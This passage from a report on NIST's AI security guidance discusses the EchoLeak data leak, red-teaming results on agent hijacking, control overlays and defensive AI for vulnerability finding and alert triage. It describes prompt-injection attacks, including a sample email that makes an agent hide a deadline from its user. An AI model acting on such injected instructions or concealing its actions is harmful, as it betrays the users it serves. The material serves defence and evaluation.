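| PR.DS-11 and RC.RP-01, backups and recovery | None | The model was working as trained, and an older copy would probably have obeyed too |

An assistant that works for one employee needs that employee's files, so a company could give Copilot exactly those permissions, record least privilege (PR.AA-05) as achieved, and still have the leak. Removing unneeded permissions does limit the damage, because an employee who can open 40 folders exposes less than one who can open the whole server. But to prevent the leak, permissions would have to change with the model's input. Once the input included a stranger's email, the system would keep private files out of it, or refuse to load anything from the web when displaying the answer.

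GV.SC-01 comes closest to supporting such a rule because it treats the email as a supplied component whose origin matters. But NIST doesn't say what to do about that origin while the model is running, and most readers will probably take the row as advice about training data.

Monitoring poses a different problem. Checking that a filter exists is easy, but someone has to try an unfamiliar way of writing a link to find out whether the filter catches it. Microsoft had a classifier on inputs and a filter on outputs, so it could reasonably have claimed to achieve DE.CM-09 the day before Aim Labs contacted it. The output filter also matches the advice on preventing leaks under PR.DS-10, which is again in the Defend column. The Secure cell explains why AI retrieval is hard to control but offers no remedy.

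ID.RA-08 was the outcome that helped most here, but the profile gives it only priority 3 under Secure and no AI-specific advice. Even with its help, the patch was not finished until about four months after the report.

### How well defences against prompt injection hold up

One carefully written email got past Microsoft's classifier. To find out whether that failure was unusual, researchers have to attack many systems many times and count the successes.

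In January 2025, what is now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made an early government attempt to test an AI agent against malicious instructions in the data it reads. It used AgentDojo, a public test kit from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including an office and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and reads data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack counts as a success if the agent carries them out. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to such attacks at the time.

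The strongest existing attack in the kit succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on held-out ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-out tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they had not been designed for. The original 11% rate mostly reflected the model's resistance to attacks already in circulation.

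CAISI also ran attacks with five different malicious goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The chance of success varied widely between cases, which kept the rate below the near 100% expected if every attempt had an independent 57% chance. All 25 attempts failed in about a fifth of the cases, and an early attempt succeeded in many others. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one danger, and CAISI recommends reporting results for each malicious task separately. Getting the agent to download and run a harmful program, for example, was one of the easier attacks and one of the most damaging.

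The largest 2026 results come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use office and business tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

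In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it made the agent take a harmful action and left no trace of that action in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker sends a message telling the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal reply and misses the deadline. A program checked what the agent had done, and a separate judge scored how well the answer hid the action.

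Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed sometimes, but attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model matters. Buyers can't judge a model's resistance from its general ability, because the two were only weakly correlated. Successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

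The drop from 81% to 0.5% does not measure progress, because the two rates were calculated differently. The 81% is the success rate of one finished attack, while the 0.5% divides all successes by all attempts, including beginners' first tries. Attackers in the competition also had some advantages, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, and did not test attackers who adapt over several turns. All 13 models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

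One family of attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat the more resistant models were likely to beat weaker ones, but not the reverse. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a resistant model without knowing which model the target uses.

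Added defences have a similar record. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily got past systems with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A supplier that quotes such a figure should be able to say who attacked the system, how often, and whether they knew how the defence worked.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

These results support the objection that a framework can list an outcome but can't require a defence that nobody has. The framework may even make a company less careful if the company buys a classifier and marks prompt injection as dealt with. NIST doesn't claim to have the missing defence. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks the public which controls help prevent prompt injection.

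They also cover which controls reduce the damage afterwards, and these controls provide the best reply to the objection. The software developer Willison (2025) argues that leaks like EchoLeak need a "lethal trifecta" of three things at once: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the leak, even if the model follows all the instructions in the attacker's email. An ordinary access system can enforce that removal, and a tester can check it without predicting what the model will do.

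NIST's request for information on agent security (Federal Register, 2026) covers both approaches, mentioning least privilege and zero trust alongside newer methods such as training models to rank some instructions above others. Given the evidence so far, an organisation should rely on the access limits and treat the model's own resistance as extra protection.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, access limits make an office assistant less useful. People buy one so that it can combine everything they have, and an assistant that can't read outside email can't compare a supplier's quote with the budget. Second, access limits do little against harm within the permitted task. The competition's harmful actions were deliberately close to what the agent was already doing. An assistant that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, and an attacker needs only that permission to hide a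 deadline. Limiting damage is therefore a good defense against data theft but a weaker one against sabotage. A person may still have to approve each of the most serious actions.

### NIST's plan for agent identity

The concept paper proposes a project to work out such limits in practice. Booth and colleagues want to apply existing identity standards to agents, so that a company can tell an agent from a person, decide what the agent may do, link it to the user it works for and record its actions. They also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, and use that information to decide what the agent may do next.

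The main standard proposed for permissions is OAuth, which many websites already use to let one service act on a person's account at another. The agent receives a token, a digital pass that can specify what the agent may open and for how long. The file server checks the token on every request, and an attacker's email can't change what the token permits. The housing association could issue its assistant a token that opens only one tenant's file and expires after a few minutes.

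A token like that wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot was an employee's genuine assistant and used files that the employee was allowed to read. The part of the proposal about tracking the origin of data is more relevant. Booth and colleagues list a standard called Next Generation Access Control, which can change permissions in response to events. A company might use it to withdraw an assistant's access to confidential files as soon as the assistant opens an email from outside, which is close to the rule that Copilot lacked.

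But the project's scope may exclude Copilot's design. Booth and colleagues exclude retrieval-augmented generation, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that EchoLeak exploited design flaws typical of assistants that use it. The boundary is hard to draw because Copilot also fits the paper's description of an agent rather well. The paper describes an agent as a system that takes instructions, gathers further context, processes it, possibly acts, and returns a response. If NIST keeps the exclusion, the project most likely to help prevent similar leaks will not cover the best-known one. The first phase also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

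One question put to the public is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps failing, and staff will be tempted to widen them until the failures stop. Another question concerns aggregation. A user may be entitled to see each of ten documents but not the conclusion an agent draws by combining them, and ordinary permissions don't address this because they apply to documents one at a time.

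NIST plans to publish a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a 10 November conference talk by one of the paper's authors. The outline still describes the demonstration project as planned.

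## NIST's control overlays for AI systems

NIST's control overlays adapt its general catalogue of controls to AI, to help turn the Profile's outcomes into working safeguards. They are broader than the agent identity project, which would cover one group of safeguards. NIST released a concept paper for the overlays on 14 August 2025, and *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* (NIST, 2025) attributes the plan to feedback at a workshop on the Profile. A month later, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explained that the overlays are needed because AI security guidelines are often very high-level, and organisations need ones they can assess consistently.

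### SP 800-53 and its baselines

SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is NIST's catalogue of controls. NIST added a few more in August 2025. The controls fall into 20 families, such as Access Control (AC) and System and Information Integrity (SI). Each control has a short statement of what the organisation must do, followed by a discussion that explains it. Some statements leave a blank for the organisation to fill in, which NIST calls an organization-defined parameter. Under RA-05, for example, an organisation must scan its systems for vulnerabilities but decides how often. Some controls also have enhancements, which strengthen them and are numbered in brackets. For example, SC-07 protects the boundary of a network, and SC-07(10) adds measures against exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data.

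Few systems need every control. NIST selects controls for three baselines in a companion volume, SP 800-53B, covering low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An organisation first judges how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, was altered by someone or became unavailable. It then uses the baseline that matches the highest of the three ratings. If the housing association judged that a leak of tenants' health details would do moderate harm and a day without the assistant would do only a little, the system would count as moderate-impact. The low baseline has 149 controls and enhancements, the moderate 287 and the high 370, according to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*.

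The organisation then tailors its baseline by filling in the parameters, adding controls for unusual risks, replacing any control it can't use with one that has a similar effect, and leaving out controls that don't apply. NIST expects the organisation to record a reason for every control it leaves out.

An overlay does this tailoring once for many organisations with the same kind of system. It can add, change or remove controls, explain what a control means for a particular technology, and set parameter values. NIST gives industrial control systems as one example. An automatic screen lock protects an office computer, but in a power station it could delay an operator who has to react to an alarm.

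### From attacks to controls

NIST named the project COSAiS, for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, and renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026 to comply with the White House order on "super intelligence". In January NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the first overlay. The method it describes starts from attacks:

1. Choose a use of AI, such as screening job applications.
2. Take the attacks on that type of AI from NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, and find the SP 800-53 controls that would prevent or limit each one.
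3. Mark the controls that belong to the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes the organisation already has.
4. Tailor the controls to the use and to a stage in the model's life: training, deployment or maintenance.

The taxonomy gives each attack a number, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning. In the 2025 edition, Hamin and colleagues list 15 attacks on predictive AI. Some make a system unusable, some make it give wrong answers, some extract private information, and one comes through suppliers.

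Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrated the method with model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model, perhaps to add a hidden trigger. They listed eleven controls that might help. For example, least privilege (AC-06) limits who can change the model, integrity checks (SI-07(01)) can detect changes, and supply chain controls (SR-03) address models that are already corrupted when they arrive. The organisation then compares this list with its existing controls to find gaps. A company might find that it runs integrity checks on its server software but not on its model files.

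That kind of gap is a good reason to keep baseline controls in the overlay, and NIST keeps them. Five of the eleven worked entries in the January outline, including AC-06, are for controls already in the moderate baseline.

### The outline for predictive AI

NIST's outline covers two uses of predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from past data. In predictive maintenance, a company analyses sensor data to predict which machines will fail, and the system orders repairs automatically. In recruitment, a company scans CVs, predicts which applicants will succeed and automates the first round of screening. The company may run either model itself or use a supplier's, and it updates the model based on which repairs proved necessary or how interviews and hires turned out.

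The main difference between the two is who controls the input. An attacker needs access to the factory's sensors or data to mislead the maintenance model, but anyone can submit a CV. The updates add to the risk, because a doctored CV that gets its author an interview may end up in the training data for the next version. NIST plans to tailor controls to each use, but none of the eleven entries yet distinguishes between the two.

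Every entry has the same layout. This is the one for AC-06, in paraphrase:

| Field | AC-06, Least Privilege |
|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Life-cycle stage | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation may manage access to the AI system through its organisation-wide identity and access system |
| Tailoring | A new discussion: minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines, at every stage of the model's life |
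| Relevant attacks | NISTAML.011 (model poisoning) and NISTAML.013 (data poisoning) |

The original control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, allows users, and programs acting for them, only the access their assigned tasks require. NIST keeps that wording and explains how it applies to AI. It advises organisations to consider giving a separate identity to each training pipeline (the chain of programs that prepares data and trains a model), each service that runs the model and each monitoring agent. Service accounts should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects the necessary permissions to change over the model's life, so an account that once needed the training data may not need it later.

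A tester can check part of this by logging in as the training pipeline and trying to open a dataset it doesn't need. The advice to "consider" separate identities is much weaker, because an organisation can follow it by considering them and deciding against them.

The list of attacks also looks incomplete. NIST says the control aims to keep the model available only to authorised people, but the entry omits model extraction, the taxonomy's name for stealing a model by querying it. The two poisoning attacks it lists by number both make a system unusable. It omits those that make a system give wrong answers, though least privilege should hinder them just as much.

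All eleven entries in the overlay change a control's discussion. Only one also sets a parameter, and none changes the control statement. This fits Pillitteri and Vassilev's view that AI systems need largely the same controls as any other software. It also makes the overlay easier to adopt, because an organisation can keep the controls it has. But the discussion only explains the control, so an organisation could ignore most of the new advice and still claim to have implemented the control.

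### Scanning and input validation

RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, is the entry that sets a parameter. NIST proposes that organisations scan when they deploy a system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at other intervals they choose based on risk. A customer can scan after a supplier's change only if the supplier announces it.

A harder problem is the range of flaws the scan can find. A conventional scanner compares installed software with a list of known flaws. It will find an outdated machine learning library, which can be as dangerous as any other outdated software, but it won't detect that a model approves every invoice containing a certain phrase, because that flaw is in the model's weights and no public list describes it.

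Yet the entry lists targeted poisoning and model poisoning as the relevant attacks. Conventional scanning helps against them only indirectly, by finding software flaws that an attacker could use to reach the model or its data. A company could therefore scan on schedule and report no vulnerabilities while running a poisoned model. NIST advises organisations to adapt their tools to model files and other AI-specific parts, but doesn't specify what the tools should look for.

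Input validation (SI-10) changes even more. NIST names it as a candidate for the overlay but has not yet written its entry. In the standard version, which STIGViewer also reproduces, an organisation checks that inputs match a specification. For example, a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100 should reject "387" and "abc". The maintenance system could use a similar rule to reject a temperature that no working sensor would report.

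Such rules catch faults and crude attacks, but evasion uses inputs that satisfy the rules and still mislead the model. Suppose an applicant adds flattering keywords to a CV in white text on a white background. The file is in an approved format and a recruiter sees nothing odd, but the screening program reads the hidden text. To catch this, the company would have to check how the input affects the model's score as well as whether the file is valid.

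One enhancement on NIST's list, SI-10(05), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. That could work well in the factory, where the company owns the sensors, but it would defeat the purpose of open recruitment.

The difficulty is even greater with language models. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10* gives the full discussion of SI-10, which also covers messages that mix data with control information. Prompt injection exploits the same mixture. NIST's entry for SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as security tools look for database commands in web forms. This is reasonable for a predictive model because system commands have a recognisable syntax, but an instruction to an AI office assistant can be any ordinary sentence, so the overlay for generative AI will need different advice.

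### Five uses and a late first draft

NIST has proposed overlays for five uses: predictive AI, generative AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* and the January outline together give this plan:

| Volume | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | What overlays are, how NIST develops them and how to use them |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Systems that forecast, classify or recommend, such as CV screening and credit decisions |
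| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Systems that create text, images and other content, such as an assistant that summarises company documents |
| IR 8605C | AI developers | Links between SP 800-53 controls and NIST's existing guidance on secure AI development and misuse |
| IR 8605D | AI agents | One agent acting with limited supervision, and several agents working together |

The schedule has slipped more than once. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for one use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it set a new target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A of the quarter ending in June 2026. It planned to release drafts of the other volumes during 2026 and 2027 and to complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

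In early December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still showed no draft of any volume. Its most detailed text was the January outline, which has only a sample of the entries NIST intends to write. NIST has written up eleven controls and enhancements and names 48 more that it might include, from penetration testing to automatic voltage control. Completion in 2027 looks optimistic because the first drafts are five months late and the harder volumes are still to come.

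NIST also changed the order of work. Generative AI was the first use case in Pillitteri and Vassilev's presentation, but the January plan put predictive AI first and agents last. Starting with predictive AI makes sense because it still accounted for most industrial uses of AI, as Hamin and colleagues wrote in 2025. It is also easier to secure and test. A maintenance model takes readings in a known form and makes a forecast that the company can later compare with what happened, whereas an agent can take more actions than anyone can list in advance. NIST can work out the format of an overlay on the simpler systems and avoid repeating mistakes across all four volumes.

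The drawback is that the guidance organisations need most will come last. A company can get fairly far in securing a forecasting model with ordinary controls, but an agent that reads email and acts on it is much harder to secure. The first overlay won't help with that, because the taxonomy doesn't include prompt injection among the attacks on predictive AI.

Putting agents last is defensible, since NIST was still asking the public in February 2026 which controls suit them. Moving generative AI out of first place is harder to justify, because companies use AI office assistants widely, EchoLeak showed in detail how one can leak data, and limiting access is a known way to reduce the damage.

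NIST has meanwhile addressed agents in other documents. NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance on agent incidents in October 2026, before any agent overlay existed. The November draft of the taxonomy, SP 2400-102, by Hamin and colleagues, is more directly useful for the overlays. The 2025 edition's section on agent security is less than a page long, but according to NIST's bulletin, the new draft has a separate index of attacks on agents so that they can be referenced precisely.

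The index matters because NIST's method starts with a list of attacks and maps each one to controls. IR 8605D had little to map before and now has at least a draft list. The new edition may also require more work on the predictive AI volume, because its sample entries cite the 2025 numbers. NIST's June proof implies that such revisions will recur, but NIST plans to publish the finished overlays in an online tool and in several data formats, which should make them easier to update.

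Until NIST publishes its overlays, organisations can use OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's. The crosswalk helps managers find relevant controls but doesn't tailor them to an AI system, which NIST's overlays are meant to do.

### What overlays add to the Profile

The Profile lists controls from NIST's catalogue without adapting them. An overlay entry explains what one control means for an AI system and names the attacks that the control should hinder. A manager can then ask a specific question, such as whether the training pipeline has its own account.

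Overlays could also make auditing more consistent. Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that SP 800-53A already provides procedures for assessing SP 800-53 controls. Auditors who know those procedures can apply them to an AI system without learning a new framework. They can use the procedures to establish who has access to what, but not to measure how often a prompt injection succeeds.

The overlay outline is more specific than the Profile about quality metrics. The Profile advises blocking a release when quality drops but gives no threshold. In the outline's entry for SA-15(01), NIST expects organisations to deploy only models that meet metrics they have set. Companies must choose their own thresholds, and a careless company can choose an easy one, but an auditor can check the model against it.

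SC-07(10), the enhancement on exfiltration, is a bigger addition because it is not in the moderate baseline. NIST advises organisations to protect deployed models against users who extract the model or its training data through normal use. It also recommends testing for this, with a frequency that depends on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is.

Elsewhere, the overlay is less helpful than the Profile. The outline has no counterpart to the Profile's advice to bind AI services in context and time. Its AC-06 entry covers permissions that change between stages of a model's life, such as training and deployment, but the housing association's assistant needs permissions that change from one email to the next. IR 8605B may cover this, since the assistant is generative AI, but NIST has not published a draft.

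### The moderate baseline as a starting point

NIST assumes that every organisation using the overlays has already implemented the moderate baseline. For many, that takes more work than anything in the overlay. NIST acknowledges in SP 800-53B that US federal agencies generally have the staff and money needed to implement the baselines, while small businesses, municipalities and first responders may not.

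The overlay can leave out controls that NIST assumes an organisation already has. In the entry for SI-04(02), on real-time monitoring, NIST assumes that tools already analyse all of the organisation's IT activity. NIST may also include an enhancement without its base control. For example, the overlay could contain advice on preventing exfiltration but no instruction to protect the network boundary, because NIST expects a company to have SC-07 already.

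Even a company that has completed the low baseline may not have formally adopted least privilege (AC-06) or input validation (SI-10), which STIGViewer lists only in the moderate and high baselines. For a company without AC-06, the overlay's entry on it would refine a control that isn't in place.

NIST did not design its control baselines, including the moderate one, for organisations that face insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who work patiently to get into one target and stay there). It advises those organisations to add further controls. AI adds to both of these risks, which the baselines cover least well. An AI assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email resembles a dishonest employee with a genuine account, and a developer's model weights could well attract the most skilled attackers. Even a company with the full moderate baseline will therefore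 need the overlays to supply many of the missing controls.

NIST asked for alternatives to the assumption and intends to revisit it. Each overlay could instead list only the baseline controls that its entries depend on. The housing association's IT manager might be able to handle a short list, but probably could not handle 287 controls.

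## Using AI for cyber defence

NIST's overlays cover protecting AI systems, while the Profile's Defend Focus Area covers using AI as a safeguard to watch a network, sort alerts or look for flaws in software. Some of these tools are already useful, but it is hard for a buyer to find out which ones, and the Profile gives limited help.

### What Defend covers

Megas and colleagues give sixteen examples of defensive uses, from spotting insider threats to answering routine requests at a help desk. Most belong to six kinds of work:

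| Work | What AI might do | A caution from the Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Separate real threats from noise and rank them | People should review the analysis (DE.AE-02) |
| Detecting anomalies | Flag unusual logins or network traffic | Check that agents stay effective over time (DE.CM-01) |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Read source code for flaws or malicious behaviour | None specific to this use |
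| Responding | Isolate a machine or follow a prepared plan | Require approval or a policy check before AI changes the network (PR.IR-01) |
| Planning recovery | Work out which systems to restore first | Confirm that AI defences work properly again afterwards (RC.RP-05) |
| Reporting | Draft incident reports and explain risks to executives | Analysts should review reports before anyone acts on them (GV.OV-03) |

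NIST warns that AI can give "confident yet incorrect answers", and the remedy it suggests most often is human review. It also expects organisations to keep evaluating "whether capabilities are sufficiently mature for their needs". The row on ranking risks (ID.RA-05) repeats this advice, with a footnote citing a Google Cloud blog post as an example of technology readiness. The post is about the company's own AI features for threat intelligence, so it is a weak guide to whether a product is ready.

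Three of the Subcategories with priority 1 under Defend show how the advice works in practice.

DE.CM-01 covers network monitoring. The opportunity listed is that AI can spot unusual patterns "faster than humans and other automated tools", and five other rows contain nearly the same sentence. NIST does not say how much faster AI is or how often it is wrong. The only consideration listed is to monitor and manage agents so that they remain effective.

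DE.AE-04 covers working out how far an attack has spread. NIST lists no opportunity for AI here, but advises people to check AI-generated estimates against ground truth. This is good advice because the check uses evidence the AI tool did not produce. For example, if a tool at the housing association reported that an intruder had opened three tenants' files, an analyst would compare that with the file server's own records before the association told tenants whether their files had been opened.

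RS.MA-02 covers triage, which means deciding which incident reports are real and which need attention first. NIST expects AI to help teams act faster and "with greater confidence", and asks for human review to make sure the actions are appropriate. These aims can conflict, because an analyst with 200 cases to approve may stop looking closely when the tool presents its results with high confidence, and the review then adds no protection.

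Reviewing everything would also cancel much of the time saved, so an organisation has to decide which actions need a person. NIST leaves most of that decision open, but it suggests setting conditions for switching off an AI tool's autonomy (ID.RA-06) and criteria for which incident notices can go out automatically and which a person must read first (RS.CO-02). A sensible rule would require less review for actions that are easy to undo, such as blocking one suspicious email for an hour, than for actions that are harder to undo, such as disconnecting a hospital's records system.

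### Finding flaws

The strongest results for defensive AI come from searching software for vulnerabilities. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software.

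The contest left out two slow steps. In ordinary software, someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, and then the maintainers have to write or accept a patch and release it. The contest organisers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could score most findings straight away.

Project Glasswing has tested AI on the whole process. Anthropic (2026) launched it on 7 April with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also searched open-source projects. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the project identified more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first month and later expanded to about 150 more organisations.

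The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The models were also increasingly able to combine several minor flaws into one working attack, which helps a company decide which ones to fix first.

It is less certain whether the new model deserves the credit. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to make software do something its owner has not authorised. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation. On that combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence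 interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

That is a clear jump in exploitation. The best models already scored near the maximum on comparable benchmarks for finding flaws, so Epoch looked at how many flaws organisations recorded. Across 21 notable organisations, high- and critical-severity flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

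Some evidence suggests that older tools could have found many of these flaws. Epoch cites the startup AISLE's claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it in a whole codebase. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding issues than earlier tools.

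*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reaches the opposite conclusion and treats the discovery of unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, however, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that this was a main reason for the restricted release. Epoch's reading fits the evidence better, because recorded flaws could rise due to more searching as well as better searching.

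A model that is better at exploiting flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. If it can build a working attack on a suspected flaw, the flaw is real, and nobody has to confirm it by hand. Epoch expects the practical gain to come mainly from fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws are serious. That would be less dramatic than finding flaws no earlier tool could detect, but checking reports takes up much of the human time spent on finding vulnerabilities.

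### Fixing them

Maintainers have patched flaws much more slowly than Anthropic has reported them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. A news report carried by longform.social gives figures for only the most serious flaws, with 530 disclosed and 75 patched, or about 14%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people.

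In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it suspicious that so few flaws had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The usual disclosure rules justify some of the secrecy in May, although they do not help maintainers patch flaws faster. Researchers normally wait 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic follows this practice and points out that the number of published flaws therefore lags behind the number found.

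Later figures suggest that the delay was more than a slow start. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixed findings across 113 projects in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made VulnCheck doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were true positives. A duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first, so the comparison does not settle whether the claim is accurate. But a high true-positive rate can overstate the benefit, because maintainers also have to read duplicate reports, which make the software no safer.

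Anthropic says in the same ledger that human triage and review limit how many flaws it can disclose. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to patch the flaws, and every affected organisation has to install the patches.

The Profile's Defend column gives little help with this bottleneck. ID.RA-08, on receiving and responding to vulnerability reports, has priority 3 under Defend, with no AI-specific advice. It has priority 1 under Thwart because attackers with AI can exploit flaws quickly and at scale. A software company that followed only the Defend column could buy an excellent scanner and still have one part-time engineer reading its reports. ID.RA-01, on finding vulnerabilities, has priority 1 under Defend but lists no opportunity to use AI to find them. NIST mentions AI vulnerability scanning briefly in its introduction to the Focus Area and in the row on secure software development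 (PR.PS-06), so readers could easily miss the best-supported use of defensive AI.

The housing association writes no software, so the main effect of Glasswing on it will be more updates to install. An AI scanner would be a poor use of its budget if the IT manager already takes a month to get to updates.

### Why most alerts are false

Sorting alerts is the first defensive use that NIST describes, and it poses a statistical problem that finding flaws does not. A detector has to classify every event on a network, almost all of them harmless, whereas a scanner can search a codebase once and stop.

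Suppose an organisation's systems record a million events a day, such as logins, file openings and network connections, and ten of them are part of attacks. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). On an average day it raises 9.9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of its alerts are correct.

This share is called precision. If $b$ is the proportion of events that are malicious (the base rate), $r$ the proportion of malicious events the detector catches (recall) and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

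$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}.$$

Here $b$ is 0.00001, so small that precision depends mainly on $f$. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would hardly change precision, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001% would raise precision to about 50%. Even a very low false-positive rate can therefore mean that almost all the alerts analysts receive are false.

If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, 1,010 alerts a day take about 168 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. Few organisations can pay for that. The rest ignore some alerts or make the detector less sensitive, and both make attackers more likely to go unnoticed.

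An AI triage tool could remove most of this work. Suppose it closes 95% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones. About 59 alerts a day would remain, cutting the review time from 168 hours to ten. Precision would rise to about 16%. The supplier could truthfully advertise a time saving of 94%.

But the tool also closes one real alert about every two days, or roughly 180 a year. Some of these will not matter, because an attack usually produces several events and analysts may catch another one. But analysts review only the remaining 59 alerts, so the organisation would not know which attacks it had missed. To find out, it would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of closed alerts. Because only about one in 1,900 closed alerts is real, a small sample would usually contain none, so the organisation should also plant simulated attacks and count how many the tool closes.

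AI poses less risk when it advises analysts than when it acts for them. An analyst who asks a tool what a command does can check the explanation and remains responsible for the decision, so a wrong answer wastes a few minutes. If a tool that closes alerts on its own makes the same mistake, an attack could continue for weeks. Evidence that AI helps analysts is therefore good support for using it as an adviser, but only weak support for letting it close alerts on its own.

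### Comparing two products

Under GV.OV-03, NIST suggests suitable measures: precision, recall and how often people override the tool. Under ID.IM-01, it warns that accuracy often gives an incomplete picture and that a combined score can hide the errors an organisation cares about most. It also advises checking that a drop in false positives has not come with more missed attacks (GV.OV-01).

Two suppliers could follow all of this advice and still publish figures that a buyer cannot compare. Consider two hypothetical detectors that their suppliers test on equal numbers of malicious and harmless events. The buyer has the network from the earlier example, with ten malicious events in a million:

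| Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.001% |
| Accuracy in the supplier's test | 99% | 90% |
| Precision in the supplier's test | 99% | More than 99.9% |
| False alerts per day on the buyer's network | 10,000 | 10 |
| Malicious events caught per day, out of 10 | 9.9 | 8 |
| Precision on the buyer's network | 0.1% | 44% |

Product A is more accurate in the test but would raise more alerts than the buyer's analysts could investigate. Product B misses two malicious events a day, but the analysts can investigate all of its alerts. Accuracy measured on the buyer's network would be no better a guide, because a detector that never raises an alert would be 99.999% accurate there.

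To make products comparable, the Profile would have to specify at least these conditions:

- **The unit.** One attack can produce 50 events, five alerts and one incident. Suppliers need to count the same thing.
- **The definition of a false-positive rate.** Some people use the term for the share of harmless events that a tool flags, and others for the share of alerts that are false. In the first example these are 0.1% and 99%.
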